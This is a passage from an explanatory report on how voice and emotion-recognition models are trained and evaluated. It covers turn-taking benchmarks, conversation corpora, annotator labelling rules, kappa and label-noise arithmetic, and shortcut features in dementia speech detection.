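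| System | Ends of turns detected, lowest to highest type | False alarms in pauses, all types | Median delay at end of turn | False interruption alarms, argumentative | False interruption alarms, casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound level | 64–79% | 63% | −0.12 s | 39% | 52% |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence mode | 94–96% | 53% | 0.28 s | 38% | 54% |
| Kyutai | 73–79% | 6% | 1.01 s | 6% | 12% |
| Voice activity projection | 82–88% | 6% | 0.37 s | 9% | 13% |
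| Gemini 3.1 Live | 61–71% | 2% | 1.23 s | – | – |

For most systems, the share of turn endings detected varied by only a few percentage points between types of conversation, but it varied by 15 points for the sound-level detector and 10 for Gemini. False interruption alarms depended much more on the type. All 12 systems tested on interruptions had a higher false-alarm rate in casual conversation than in argument, and Kyutai's rate was twice as high.

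Casual conversation also contains more backchannels to misread, so a user would notice a larger difference than these rates suggest. If voice activity projection reacts to backchannels at the rates in the table, it would make $5.2\times0.13\approx0.68$ false alarms a minute in casual talk and $3.1\times0.09\approx0.28$ in argument. The machine would then wrongly fall silent after an "mm-hm" or similar about seven times in a ten-minute chat and three times in a ten-minute argument. A developer who tested only on arguments would underestimate the rate in casual talk by more than half.

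None of the systems matched human timing. Excluding interruptions, people in these conversations began to speak a median of 0.15 seconds before the other person finished. The sound-level detector came close only because it was triggered by most pauses. The ranking of the other systems is less certain, because Jiang and colleagues retrained those with usable training code on another 104 hours of conversation labelled the same way, but tested commercial products without retraining them. The test of Gemini is also somewhat unfair, since a recorded speaker cannot react to what the machine says.

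Requiring consensus among annotators also affects the scores. It removed 16.5% of the events they marked in argumentative dialogues but only 10.9% in instructional ones, and the dialogue types with the most disputes over the floor lost the largest share. For most of the lost events, the annotators agreed on the timing but not the label. Typically they disagreed about whether someone speaking over another person had taken the turn.

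The consensus rule changes which type of dialogue seems to contain the most interruptions. Annotators marked slightly more per minute in collaborative dialogues than in argumentative ones, but after the rule was applied, argumentative dialogues had about 12 each and collaborative ones about 8. This may be because it is harder to agree that a helpful interjection is an interruption. The scoring ignores whatever a system does during disputed events, so the scores describe the clearer cases, as with the podcast clips whose emotion listeners could not agree on. Real casual conversation is probably harder than it appears from the table.

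### What voice models learn from

A full-duplex voice model listens and speaks at the same time, so it can say "mm-hm" while the user talks or stop when the user interrupts. To learn this from people, it needs recordings with accurate timing and each speaker on a separate channel. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts only about 5,000 hours of suitable public conversation, mostly English telephone calls. This leaves out Seamless Interaction, which would nearly double the total. The table shows the main English collections.

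| Collection | Medium | Recorded | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Telephone | Early 1990s | about 260 |
| Fisher | Telephone | 2003–04 | about 2,000 |
| CANDOR | Video call | 2020 | about 850 |
| Seamless Interaction | Mostly in the same room | 2024–25 | 4,065 |

CANDOR contains 1,650 conversations between strangers aged 19 to 66 across the United States, according to *DiverseDialogue* (2024). Someone building a model for conversations between old friends, or for people over 70, would find no examples of either in it.

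Kyutai released Moshi, a full-duplex model, in 2024 and credits its turn-taking to a training stage that used Fisher. Moshi's timing therefore came largely from American telephone calls made twenty years earlier. MinMo, another voice model, used 3,000 hours of real dialogue and 1,000 hours of simulated dialogue, which its developers labelled with automatic rules. Companies also have recordings from call centres and their own products, but they seldom disclose how many or what kind.

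Because real recordings are scarce, developers make synthetic ones. In the simplest method, a language model writes a script and speech software reads the two parts in different voices. This produces turns that don't overlap. Developers can then shift the timing so that some replies start early, or insert backchannels while the other voice is talking. They need real conversations that contain backchannels before they can insert natural ones.

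MinMo's developers drew the gap $T$ between simulated turns from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4. A negative gap means that the reply begins before the previous turn has ended. Its probability is

$$P(T<0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0-0.6}{0.4}\right)=\Phi(-1.5)\approx0.07$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. About 7% of changes of speaker in such dialogue would therefore begin in overlap, compared with 43% in Switchboard and 64% in TurnBench. A model trained only on these gaps would learn to be far more polite than people are. MinMo's real recordings may correct this to some extent.

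Lu and colleagues find that public training data rarely includes two people talking at once for more than a moment, or a voice that is not addressing the machine, such as a passenger or a television. HumDial, a 2026 collection, deliberately includes speech not addressed to the machine, but one of its training sets has only about 120 examples, a number that a household might produce in a week.

They argue that training data, more than a model's design, limit how well current systems handle such moments. As evidence, they compare models with similar designs, such as OmniFlatten and Mini-Omni2, whose developers report different abilities. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because nobody trained the same model on two sets of data, and developers who do not report an ability may not have tested for it. Moshi's developers did not report how the model performs when trained without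 Fisher.

### Acted and unacted conversation in Seamless Interaction

Meta's Seamless Interaction is the largest of these collections, with 4,284 native English speakers recorded in ten American cities. Its "naturalistic" part has 2,745 hours of conversation between people who were not acting. About half of it comes from pairs who already knew each other, mostly friends. Its "improvised" part has 1,320 hours of role-play, mostly between professional actors, who could safely play a bully or a paranoid patient.

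Both parts contain prompted behaviour. In a naturalistic session, one person might be asked to describe a time when someone criticised them unfairly. Conversations lasted two to ten minutes. A moderator watched every session, started and ended each conversation, and stepped in if people gave personal details or turned to politics. Agrawal and colleagues cut the time between prompts, when participants read their instructions, got distracted or talked about the study, and they say this left hundreds of hours of data unreleased. The unreleased data may well include the most spontaneous talk they recorded.

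An estimated 10% of the released conversations still have wrong start or end times or the wrong prompt attached. Among the 52% of participants who filled in a personality questionnaire, high extraversion and openness were more common than in the American population. Quiet people are probably scarce in the recordings, which is a problem for modelling how they take turns.

Berner and colleagues used about 400 hours from this collection to test whether a turn-taking model trained on acted conversation works on unacted conversation, and the reverse. The main task was to predict, during a silence, whether the person who had just spoken would continue (a hold) or the other would take over (a shift). In the table, "acted" means the improvised part. The loss measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from what happened over the next two seconds, so lower is better.

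| Trained on | Tested on | Loss | Balanced accuracy | Holds recognised | Shifts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted | Acted | 2.24 | 79.4% | 87.2% | 71.6% |
| Unacted | Acted | 2.30 | 77.8% | 89.4% | 66.2% |
| Acted | Unacted | 2.04 | 77.8% | 84.1% | 71.5% |
| Unacted | Unacted | 2.01 | 77.0% | 88.4% | 65.7% |

Training on acted conversation gave slightly higher balanced accuracy, even on unacted conversation, but loss was lower when the training and test data came from the same part. Berner and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. They separately tested one model trained on both parts. Its accuracy did not differ significantly between acted and unacted silences, but its loss was clearly lower on unacted conversation.

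Models trained on acted conversation predicted more shifts and fewer holds than those trained on unacted conversation, whichever part they were tested on. The acted part has a slightly higher ratio of shifts to holds (0.24 against 0.21), so the models may simply have learned how often each event occurs. A developer could adjust for this after training by moving the decision threshold.

If uncorrected, the leaning towards predicting shifts would affect users more than balanced accuracy suggests. Unacted conversations had 1.41 shifts and 6.56 holds a minute. Each minute, the model trained on acted conversation would recognise about 1.01 of the shifts and wrongly predict a shift in $0.16\times6.56\approx1.05$ of the holds. The model trained on unacted conversation would recognise 0.93 shifts and make 0.76 such errors. Training on acted conversation would therefore produce 9% more correct replies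 but 38% more replies that cut the speaker off, which is a bad trade-off for a driver who needs time to find the words.

Berner and colleagues kept each conversation in either the training or the test data but let the same pairs appear in both, although the collection's official split keeps participants apart. Their models could have learned how particular pairs take turns, and the researchers advise treating the scores as an upper bound. The overlap also biases the comparison in the table. A model tested on the part of the collection it was trained on could be tested on pairs from its training data, but this could rarely happen with the other part, because only about 250 people took part in both. Models may therefore transfer between acted and unacted conversation a little better than these figures show. Testing them on new pairs would show whether they do.

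### Languages and short responses

All four collections in the table of training data are in English. In *Building and curating conversational corpora for diversity-aware language science and technology*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2022) searched for recordings of informal, unscripted conversation in other languages and brought together 705 hours in 67 languages and varieties from 28 language families. About three-quarters of the collections came from projects documenting languages, many with few speakers. The average is about ten and a half hours per language, compared with 2,000 hours of English in Fisher alone. The 67 are about 1% of the world's languages.

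Ten hours may be enough for some purposes. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found likely backchannels without knowing the language, by looking for a short item that one speaker keeps repeating between the other's longer, varied turns. A short item between a turn and a near-copy of that turn is probably a request to repeat it, like "huh?". They estimate that an hour of conversation can reveal the most important of these words, though someone who knows the language still has to check the results. Training a full-duplex model takes far more conversation.

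Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also compared conversation with the recordings that developers use to train speech recognition, which are mostly of people reading aloud. In Hungarian, Dutch and Catalan, the most common length of a conversational turn was 0.5 seconds, while the most common length of a clip in Common Voice, a large collection of read sentences, was 4.6 seconds. Half a second is the length of "oh", "yes" or "mm". Such words are rare in read sentences, and recognition software often misses them. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite a study of Swedish in which systems from several companies frequently returned nothing for short utterances in spontaneous speech. If a team measures how responsive a depressed person is by counting "mm-hm" in automatic transcripts, the count will depend partly on how many the software missed.

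Turn lengths from different collections are hard to compare because researchers define a turn differently. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse count "mm-hm" as a turn, and their mean across 22 of these languages was 1.8 seconds. TurnBench, a collection of English conversations, labels "mm-hm" separately, and its mean was 9.2 seconds. At least some of this fivefold difference comes from how turns were counted.

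### Privacy and detail at a real event

*ConfLab* (Raman, Vargas-Quiros and colleagues, 2022) recorded 48 people at a networking session during a scientific conference in France in 2019. Unlike the recordings described so far, it shows people moving between groups at an event that matters to them. Newcomers could meet the conference's organisers there, so making a good impression had some value. People walked around, carried bags, checked their phones and left when they liked.

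To record natural behaviour at a real event, the researchers gave up much of the detail that a studio provides. The only video they released is from cameras directly overhead, which shows few faces. They withheld the side views on the advice of an ethics committee. Each participant wore a badge that recorded movement, nearby badges and sound. The badge sampled sound only 1,250 times a second, which preserves frequencies below 625 Hz. That is enough to capture the pitch of a voice but not most consonants, so words are hard to make out.

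The lost detail limits what a model can learn. Annotators had to judge from silent video who was speaking, and they agreed only moderately. The best model used movement and posture to detect speech in people who were not in its training data, and reached an AUROC of 0.82. It classified 77.5% of three-second windows correctly, compared with about 71% for always answering "not speaking". A window counted as speech only if the person spoke for more than half of it, so a half-second "mm-hm" is lost. Smiles are missing too, although Berner and colleagues found facial movements more useful for predicting turns than gaze or posture.

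ConfLab captures how groups form and break up, which recordings of two people in separate booths cannot. Sixteen minutes of its annotated video contain 119 separate groups of two or more people. Members of one group sometimes hold more than one conversation at once, which makes it hard to tell who is talking to whom.

However, the event was not entirely independent of the study, because the researchers designed it with the conference's organisers, recruited volunteers, and promised them a report on their own networking. The participants were multimedia researchers, who probably knew better than most people what a sensor badge can reveal. Raman and colleagues warn that findings from this group may not hold for the general population.

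### When the other speaker is a machine

In all these collections people talk to other people, but the drivers will talk to an app. People adapt their language to the listener, so they may well speak differently to a machine. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) therefore recommends starting with people who would benefit from a language interface for a particular task. Researchers then record those people as they use a simulated system, in which a hidden human "wizard" does the machine's work. After training a model on the recordings, the researchers ask the same kind of people to try it.

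Few benchmarks come about this way. De Vries and colleagues describe five common departures.

| Departure | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic language | A grammar or template generates the questions | Long, odd sentences and few words like "it" or "them" |
| Artificial task | People direct a robot to a random spot in a building | Many instructions to turn left or right, where a user would probably just ask for an object |
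| Wrong participants | Sighted people ask questions about pictures | The questions differ from those of blind users |
| Scripts and priming | People follow written instructions to book a hotel | They copy the wording, and the search ends after two attempts at most |
| Single turn | Questions come from the logs of a search engine | No follow-up questions |

The best evidence is about recording the wrong participants. "VQA: Visual Question Answering", which introduced a well-known dataset of questions about pictures, gave helping blind people as one motivation. But the questions came from sighted workers, who were asked to stump a "smart robot". Another project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people. Of these questions, 21% required reading text in the picture. Many were conversational or incomplete, and some had no answer because the photograph was blurred or missed the object. Models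 built for VQA did poorly on the VizWiz questions, especially those about text.

Datasets that leave out follow-up questions also miss much of what people ask. De Vries and colleagues cite a small study of people querying a database, in which 36% of questions made sense only given earlier ones. Even benchmarks with long conversations usually test one reply at a time and assume that the earlier turns went well. When an app misunderstands a real user, the user will say something that appears nowhere in the data, because a human wizard would not have made that mistake. Testing Gemini on half of a recorded conversation has the same weakness.

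De Vries and colleagues accept that artificial tasks can be useful for trying out new methods, which is close to Mook's defence of unrepresentative experiments. They object to years of small improvements on such tasks, because nobody knows whether users would benefit. Their 2020 paper covers typed language and leaves speech for later, but their advice to start by collecting a small, realistic test set suits speech at least as well.

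For the drivers' app, the team could train on Fisher and synthetic dialogue and record real drivers for the test set. Each driver would use their own phone, at home after a shift, to talk to a team member who plays the app through a synthetic voice. The drivers should know that the study is recording them, and learn afterwards that they were talking to a team member. They should get no script, or they will repeat the team's own phrases. The team member will sometimes answer too slowly or talk over a driver. The team should keep those moments, because the app will make the same mistakes and the recordings will show how drivers respond.

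## Labelling the recordings

Before a model can learn from the drivers' conversations, each recording needs a label. The label can come from what the team told a person to show, what the person reports feeling, what observers perceive, or an outside record such as a diagnosis. These sources often give different labels for the same recording, and a model trained on labels from one source learns to predict only that source's labels.

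### Four labels for one clip

Suppose the team films Tomasz, a 41-year-old driver, for 30 seconds. It wants cheerful speech for comparison, so it asks him to talk about his week as if it had gone well. He smiles and describes a delivery to a bakery. Afterwards he ticks "sad" on a short form. Of three annotators who watch the clip, two choose "nervous" and one chooses "happy". Four days later a clinician interviews him and diagnoses a depressive episode.

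| Source | Label | What a model trained on such labels can claim to predict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Happy | Which emotion the team asked for | Ignores what the person felt |
| Self-report | Sad | What people say they feel | People may hide a feeling or lack a word for it |
| Observers | Nervous | What people like these annotators perceive | Annotators see behaviour, not feelings |
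| Outside record | Depressed | What a clinician would diagnose | Describes weeks, not 30 seconds |

These labels may all be correct. Georgiou and colleagues distinguish recognising the expression someone displays from inferring the state behind it, and note that annotators label the main face benchmarks from displayed behaviour. A model could therefore match such labels perfectly and still miss that Tomasz is sad.

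Outside records involve human judgement too. The clinician relies partly on what Tomasz says, and a court's finding that a witness lied depends on what a judge or jury believed. A depression questionnaire is also a self-report, though it covers two weeks rather than half a minute.

The right source of labels depends on the use. In its statement for the drivers' app, the team names a clinician's diagnosis as the construct. Labels from observers would be cheaper, but they would measure a different construct. If the app only had to detect when a driver sounds upset and reply more gently, observers' labels would work well.

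Intended and perceived emotion can differ a great deal. The million face images in *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) came from search engine queries such as "furious young lady". Annotators labelled 12% of the images returned for anger as angry and 30% as happy. They labelled only 4% of the images returned for fear as fearful. Using the search terms as labels would have contradicted the annotators' judgement for most images.

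### Whether a face shows what someone feels

People often treat observers' labels as if they were records of feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the evidence supports this for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It sets four conditions for inferring anger from a scowl. Angry people must usually scowl (reliability), people who are not angry must seldom scowl (specificity), both must hold in other settings and cultures (generalizability), and the people studied must really have been angry (validity).

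An analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants measured how reliably emotions occur with the predicted facial expressions. People made the predicted face in about 19% of emotional episodes. That is generally more often than chance, but it means that most angry people in these studies did not scowl. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and that of the predicted expression was 0.32.

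Few studies report how often people make the same face *without* the emotion, so specificity is largely unknown. It matters a great deal. Say that people are angry in 5% of moments and scowl in 19% of those. If they also scowl in 5% of all other moments, perhaps because they are concentrating, then

$$P(\text{angry}\mid\text{scowl})=\frac{0.19\times0.05}{0.19\times0.05+0.05\times0.95}\approx0.17$$

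If people scowl in only 1% of the moments when they aren't angry, the probability that a scowling person is angry is 50%. These two rates are invented, but the accuracy of software that reports "angry" whenever it detects a scowl depends on the real rate, which its developers probably don't know.

Studies outside the laboratory give similar results. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies in which researchers observed judo fighters who had just won a match. The researchers looked for the smile that also wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which many people take as a sign of real happiness. In one study, only 8 of 55 winners showed it, all while interacting with someone. In the other, 25 of 119 did. Barrett and colleagues found no studies that had measured facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies.

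Validity is the hardest condition to establish, because no objective measure identifies anger. Researchers ask people what they feel, watch how they behave, or assume that an insult makes them angry. A match between a face and one of these criteria is an agreement between human judgements, and Barrett and colleagues object to calling that accuracy. They think people do communicate many things with their faces, but that what a movement means depends on the context.

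Defenders of basic emotion theory, which holds that a few emotions each have a characteristic expression, accept that expressions vary. They attribute much of the variation to separate processes, such as social rules about which feelings to show. This defence offers little help to annotators, who will miss a driver's sadness whether he is hiding it or it has no typical expression.

The two sides also interpret the same results differently. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) updated the analysis and found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the intensity of feeling and expression was 0.30. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial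 signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from these results, because the association was up to one and a half times the average effect in social psychology. It added that the analysis left out relevant studies, such as those comparing the same person in different emotional states, which would have strengthened the association.

Both readings are defensible. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that feelings affect facial expressions, but the intensity of one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, which is far too little for judging an individual driver's feelings from their face.

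Another reply is that researchers have tested the wrong expressions. *Mapping the Passions* (2019) argues that people distinguish dozens of emotions, using face, body and voice together, so the failure of six standard faces is weak evidence about what expressions can reveal in general. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with each viewer's report on 34 emotions. When they averaged over viewers, expressions predicted the feelings a video aroused with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate.

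A film studio could therefore learn from the faces of a hundred viewers whether a scene is sad, but the drivers' app has only one driver at a time. The averages may also be higher than in ordinary life, because Cowen and colleagues told viewers to use their faces expressively. They added this instruction after some people in pilot tests said they had suppressed their reactions. The Japanese survey had only 61 participants, who watched an average of 274 videos each.

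Labels from observers are best described as perceived emotion. The team can use its annotators' votes to support the claim that listeners thought Tomasz sounded sad, but to claim that he was sad, it would need at least his own report.

### Categories, scales and clip length

Annotators can choose from a list of emotions or place a recording on a scale. AffectNet's annotators first chose among seven emotions, neutral, "none of these", "uncertain" and "no face", then rated valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how excited the person is). Categories are easy to explain but fit mixed feelings badly. Scales record intensity, but anger and fear can get nearly the same ratings because both are unpleasant and agitated.

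For AffectNet images rated by two annotators, the correlation between their ratings was 0.82 for valence and 0.57 for arousal. Mollahosseini and colleagues suggest that arousal is more subjective, especially in a still image. The emotion labels were not independent of the valence and arousal ratings, because the annotation software stored an expected range of valence and arousal for each emotion and displayed a warning when an annotator went outside it. Annotators could overrule the warning, but a model whose emotion predictions are consistent with its valence and arousal predictions may partly have learned the software's ranges.

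The list of categories can also influence what researchers find. Cowen and Keltner began their studies with 34 emotion words and found many distinct dimensions of emotion. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* contrasts this with work by Han and Adolphs, who used different methods and found a very different number of dimensions. It also reports that Barrett and others object that Cowen and Keltner's analysis tends to recover the categories it started with. A team building a model can avoid most of this dispute by listing only the states that its application would respond to differently and letting annotators choose more than one.

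Clip length should match how long the state being labelled lasts, since ten seconds can be too long for a startled look and too short for depression. Labels from different sources can also cover different stretches of time. In the study by Cowen and colleagues, observers rated every two seconds of each reaction, but viewers reported their feelings once for the whole video, which lasted at least eight seconds, so a viewer's report may not fit every two-second piece.

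### What annotators see and hear

Vargas Quirós (2024), in *Towards the Automatic Assessment of Social Experience in in-the-wild Mingling Settings*, compared annotations of laughter by people who had access to different combinations of signals, such as video or audio. Their intensity ratings differed significantly, so he argues against treating intensity as a fixed property of a laugh. The condition with the highest agreement between annotators did not necessarily produce the best model, so a team that chose its labelling procedure by agreement alone could end up with a worse one.

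Knowing the situation also changes how people judge emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. People who rated the photographs inferred different emotions when they could also read the scenario. The actors used moderately reliable and specific expressions only for fear, happiness and surprise. This is another reason for caution about posed data, since the same instruction can produce very different faces.

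If a model is meant to predict what a listener would perceive on the telephone, its annotators should hear only the sound, because video could give them cues that the model will never receive. If it is meant to predict what the speaker felt, annotators should get whatever brings their answers closest to speakers' own reports, even if the model will receive less information. Either way, the team should publish what annotators saw and heard, because people who only hear a recording may use the label "sad" differently from people who watch it.

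### The number and background of annotators

Additional annotators help when their mistakes are independent. If each annotator labels about 80% of clips correctly, a majority vote of three will be correct for about 90%, and a majority vote of five for about 94%. If they all make the same mistakes, five are no better than one. Money usually limits how many annotators label each item. AffectNet's 12 annotators labelled about 450,000 images, and all but 36,000 were labelled by only one person.

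With a single annotator per clip, a lot depends on who that annotator is. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared the people who labelled IEMOCAP, the collection of acted dialogues. Three of them each labelled more than half of its 10,039 clips. "Neutral" made up 8% of one annotator's labels, 22% of another's and 53% of the third's. They did not label exactly the same clips, but it is hard to believe that the clips explain a difference that large. (These percentages count only four emotions: neutral, anger, sadness and happiness.)

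Annotators' culture may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* finds that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had very similar meanings across the cultures it compared. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, based on two studies in northern Tanzania, finds little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in faces. Both results could be right if people learn what expressions mean from a culture that much of the modern world now shares. But the papers also used different methods, which may explain some of the difference.

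AffectNet collected faces by searching in six languages, including Arabic and Farsi, but hired all 12 annotators at the University of Denver. Its labels show how those 12 people perceived the faces, which may differ from how the people pictured would perceive each other. For the drivers' recordings, some annotators should be drivers and some should share the first language of drivers who have an accent. The team can then check whether the groups label the same clips differently.

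Software can label far more recordings than people can. Mollahosseini and colleagues describe EmotioNet, a collection of a million face images. Experienced coders marked facial movements in 100,000 of them, and a program labelled the other 900,000. The program was about 80% accurate when compared with the coders.

A team could use a language model to label transcripts or clips, but it should first compare the model's labels with those of several people, separately for each class and group of speakers. The same model will tend to repeat its mistakes, so five runs are not equivalent to five independent annotators. The test set should keep its human labels, because otherwise a high score may show only that one model has learned to imitate another.

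### Agreement on a rare class

Percentage agreement can be misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators listen to 1,000 clips of drivers' calls and mark the angry ones.

| | Second annotator: angry | Second annotator: not angry |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: angry** | 10 | 20 |
| **First annotator: not angry** | 20 | 950 |

They agree on 960 clips, or 96%. But each marked 3% of clips as angry, so by chance they would agree on

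$$0.03^2+0.97^2=0.9418$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{0.96-0.9418}{1-0.9418}\approx0.31$$

When few clips are angry, two annotators can disagree about only 40 of 1,000 clips, which is 96% agreement, and yet when one hears anger, the other agrees only a third of the time. A model trained to detect anger from these labels would be learning from very doubtful examples. If half the clips were angry and the annotators still disagreed about 40, agreement would again be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92.

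Kappa therefore depends on how common the class is as well as how careful the annotators are, so two datasets with different proportions of anger are hard to compare by kappa alone. The team should publish the whole table. If it wants to know how well annotators recognise anger, it should also have them label extra clips likely to contain anger, since ten agreed cases are too few to learn much from.

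Two annotators labelled each of 36,000 images in AffectNet, and they agreed on 60.7% of them. If they used each category as often as it appears in the whole collection, they would agree on about 19% by chance, which makes kappa about 0.52. The annotators had completed three training sessions of 200 images each, so lack of practice is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed.

Agreement varied widely between categories. When one annotator chose "happy", the other agreed 80% of the time, compared with 51% for "neutral" and 10% for "none of these". When one annotator labelled a face surprised, the other labelled it fearful about one time in seven. The 60.7% average also includes images without a usable face, on which agreement was 84%, so agreement about expressions alone was probably lower.

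### Rules for disagreement

When two annotators disagreed about an AffectNet test image, Mollahosseini and colleagues used the label that matched the original search term, if either did. That settled 29.5% of the disagreements. For the rest they picked one of the two labels at random. Since annotators disagreed on 39.3% of the images, random choice decided about $0.393\times0.705\approx28\%$ of the test labels. No model can predict a coin toss, so the best possible expected accuracy on this test set is about

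$$1-\frac{0.28}{2}=0.86$$

Collections with more annotators usually rely on votes. The majority rule requires one emotion to receive more than half the votes for a clip, while the plurality rule requires only that it receive more votes than any other. Both rules discard clips without a winner. Chou proposes an all-inclusive rule that keeps every clip. For testing, it accepts each emotion whose share of the votes exceeds one divided by the number of emotions, so the threshold for four emotions is a quarter.

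| Five votes | Majority | Plurality | All-inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 neutral, 1 angry, 1 sad | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| 2 neutral, 1 happy, 1 angry, 1 sad | No label | Neutral | Neutral |
| 2 neutral, 2 angry, 1 sad | No label | No label | Neutral and angry |

The majority rule removes 45% of the clips in MSP-Podcast, 36% in CREMA-D and 31% in IEMOCAP. The plurality rule removes 20%, 9% and 25% respectively. Like TurnBench's consensus filter, both rules remove the clips that people find hardest to judge.

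Chou trained models under each rule and tested them under all three, using four collections of English speech and several training methods. The table gives the average macro F1 over 18 experiments. The scores are comparable only within a column, because the scoring in the two right-hand columns can accept more than one emotion per clip.

| Training rule | Clips with a majority | Clips with a plurality | All clips | Only clips without a plurality |
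|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 40.8 | 31.5 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Plurality | 41.9 | 33.8 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| All-inclusive | 40.5 | 34.2 | 41.7 | 40.2 |

Models trained only on clear clips did worst on the unclear ones. Most of the improvement came from replacing the majority rule with the plurality rule. Switching from the plurality rule to the all-inclusive rule improved results by less than a point on all clips and worsened them by 1.4 points on the clearest. The extra training data does not fully explain the benefit of disputed clips, because when Chou cut the training sets to the same size, the all-inclusive rule still gave better results than the others on unclear clips and on the full test set.

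The best rule also varied between collections. The plurality rule performed best under two of the three training methods on the main emotion labels of MSP-Podcast, by far the largest of the four collections.

Chou also checked whether the benefit carries over to another collection by training on MSP-Podcast and testing on MSP-Improv, which consists of acted conversations. The all-inclusive rule beat the better of the other two by 0.2 to 1.4 points on four of five test sets and lost by 1.9 points on the fifth. These differences are small and come from one pair of collections, so they are weak evidence that the training rule matters much for transfer.

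The rule used for testing deserves more attention because a score based only on podcast clips with a majority label covers 55% of the clips, while a product would have to respond to all of them. Publishing every annotator's vote, instead of one final label per clip, would let other researchers calculate the score under whichever rule suits their use.

### Random errors in labels

Some labels will be wrong whichever rule a team chooses. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of clips, and 20% of the test labels are wrong at random. The model matches the label when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its measured accuracy is

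$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$$

A perfect model would score only 80% on this test. If $a$ is the true accuracy and $e$ the share of wrong labels, the measured accuracy $m$ is

$$m=a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

which rearranges to

$$a=\frac{m-e}{1-2e}$$

A team that knows its labels are 20% wrong can therefore work back from a measured accuracy of 74% to a true accuracy of 90%. By the same formula, label errors shrink the measured difference between two models to $1-2e$ times its true size. Two models that are right 90% and 80% of the time would score 74% and 68%, so the team needs a larger test set to tell them apart.

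Random errors do more damage when a class is rare. If 200 of the firm's 4,000 drivers are depressed and 20% of labels are wrong, 160 depressed drivers have the correct label, but 760 of the 3,800 others are wrongly labelled "depressed". Only 160 of the 920 people with that label are depressed, so a perfect model would appear to have a hit rate of 17%.

Random labelling errors partly cancel out in training. Most of a thousand similar clips still have the right label, and a model with enough data can learn the correct rule from them.

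### Systematic errors in labels

Systematic errors don't cancel out, and a model can learn them. Suppose the annotators hear every slow speaker as sad, and that this makes 20% of the labels wrong. A model that has learned the same error could score 100% against those labels while being right about only 80% of the clips, whereas a model that is always right would score 80%. A team comparing the two scores would choose the worse model, and collecting more labels from the same annotators would only make the team more confident in that choice.

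Chou's comparison of annotators shows how closely a model can follow one person's labelling habits. He trained a separate model on each person's labels and tested them all on clips with a majority label. The model trained on the person who seldom chose "neutral" recognised 8% of the neutral clips, while the model trained on the person who chose it about half the time recognised 81%. Neither habit would have looked like an error if he had tested each model only against its own annotator's labels.

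High agreement between annotators does not rule out these errors, since annotators who share a habit agree with each other. To find the errors, the team needs labels from a different source for at least some of the recordings. It could ask clinicians to assess 200 randomly chosen drivers, then check whether the annotators' mistakes are more common among slow speakers or people speaking their second language. Clinicians can also have shared habits, so the drivers' own reports would be a useful further check. If the annotators' mistakes are concentrated in one group, correcting the overall score with the formula for random errors would give the wrong answer, and the team should relabel that group's recordings before training.

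## Checking whether the model reads the person or the recording procedure

Even when the labels are correct, a model can predict them from something other than behaviour. If Ana's team had recorded its depressed participants in the hospital and the others in a university office, as in the earlier example, the model could have learned to predict depression from the hum of the hospital's ventilation. The hum would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not part of the behaviour of interest.

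### Traces of the recording procedure

Any step that differs between the groups can leave differences in the recordings that a model can use to predict the label. Patients may get a different microphone or a longer session, or researchers may record them a year before the controls. An interviewer who hears a worrying answer will ask more about it. If clips of one person are in both the training and the test data, the model can even get the label right by recognising the voice.

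The clearest example of a trace in background noise comes from dementia research. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied the Pitt corpus, in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy older people describe a picture. They cut out all the speech, joined the remaining silences and trained a model on them. It distinguished patients from controls with 98.9% accuracy. On silences from Mandarin recordings of the same task, accuracy was 57.3%. Another model, trained on the Pitt participants' speech, classified 83.1% of participants correctly when tested on only their interviewers' speech.

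Liu and colleagues then removed steady background noise and evened out the volume. Accuracy on the Pitt silences fell to 63.1%, about what a model would score by always answering "Alzheimer's", since the recordings came from 168 patients and 99 controls. Accuracy on the full Pitt recordings fell from 97.2% to 82%, but on the Mandarin recordings it hardly changed (81% to 80.7%). The cleaning therefore does not seem to destroy real signs of dementia, and about 15 points of the original Pitt score probably came from noise or volume.

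### Three collections of depression interviews

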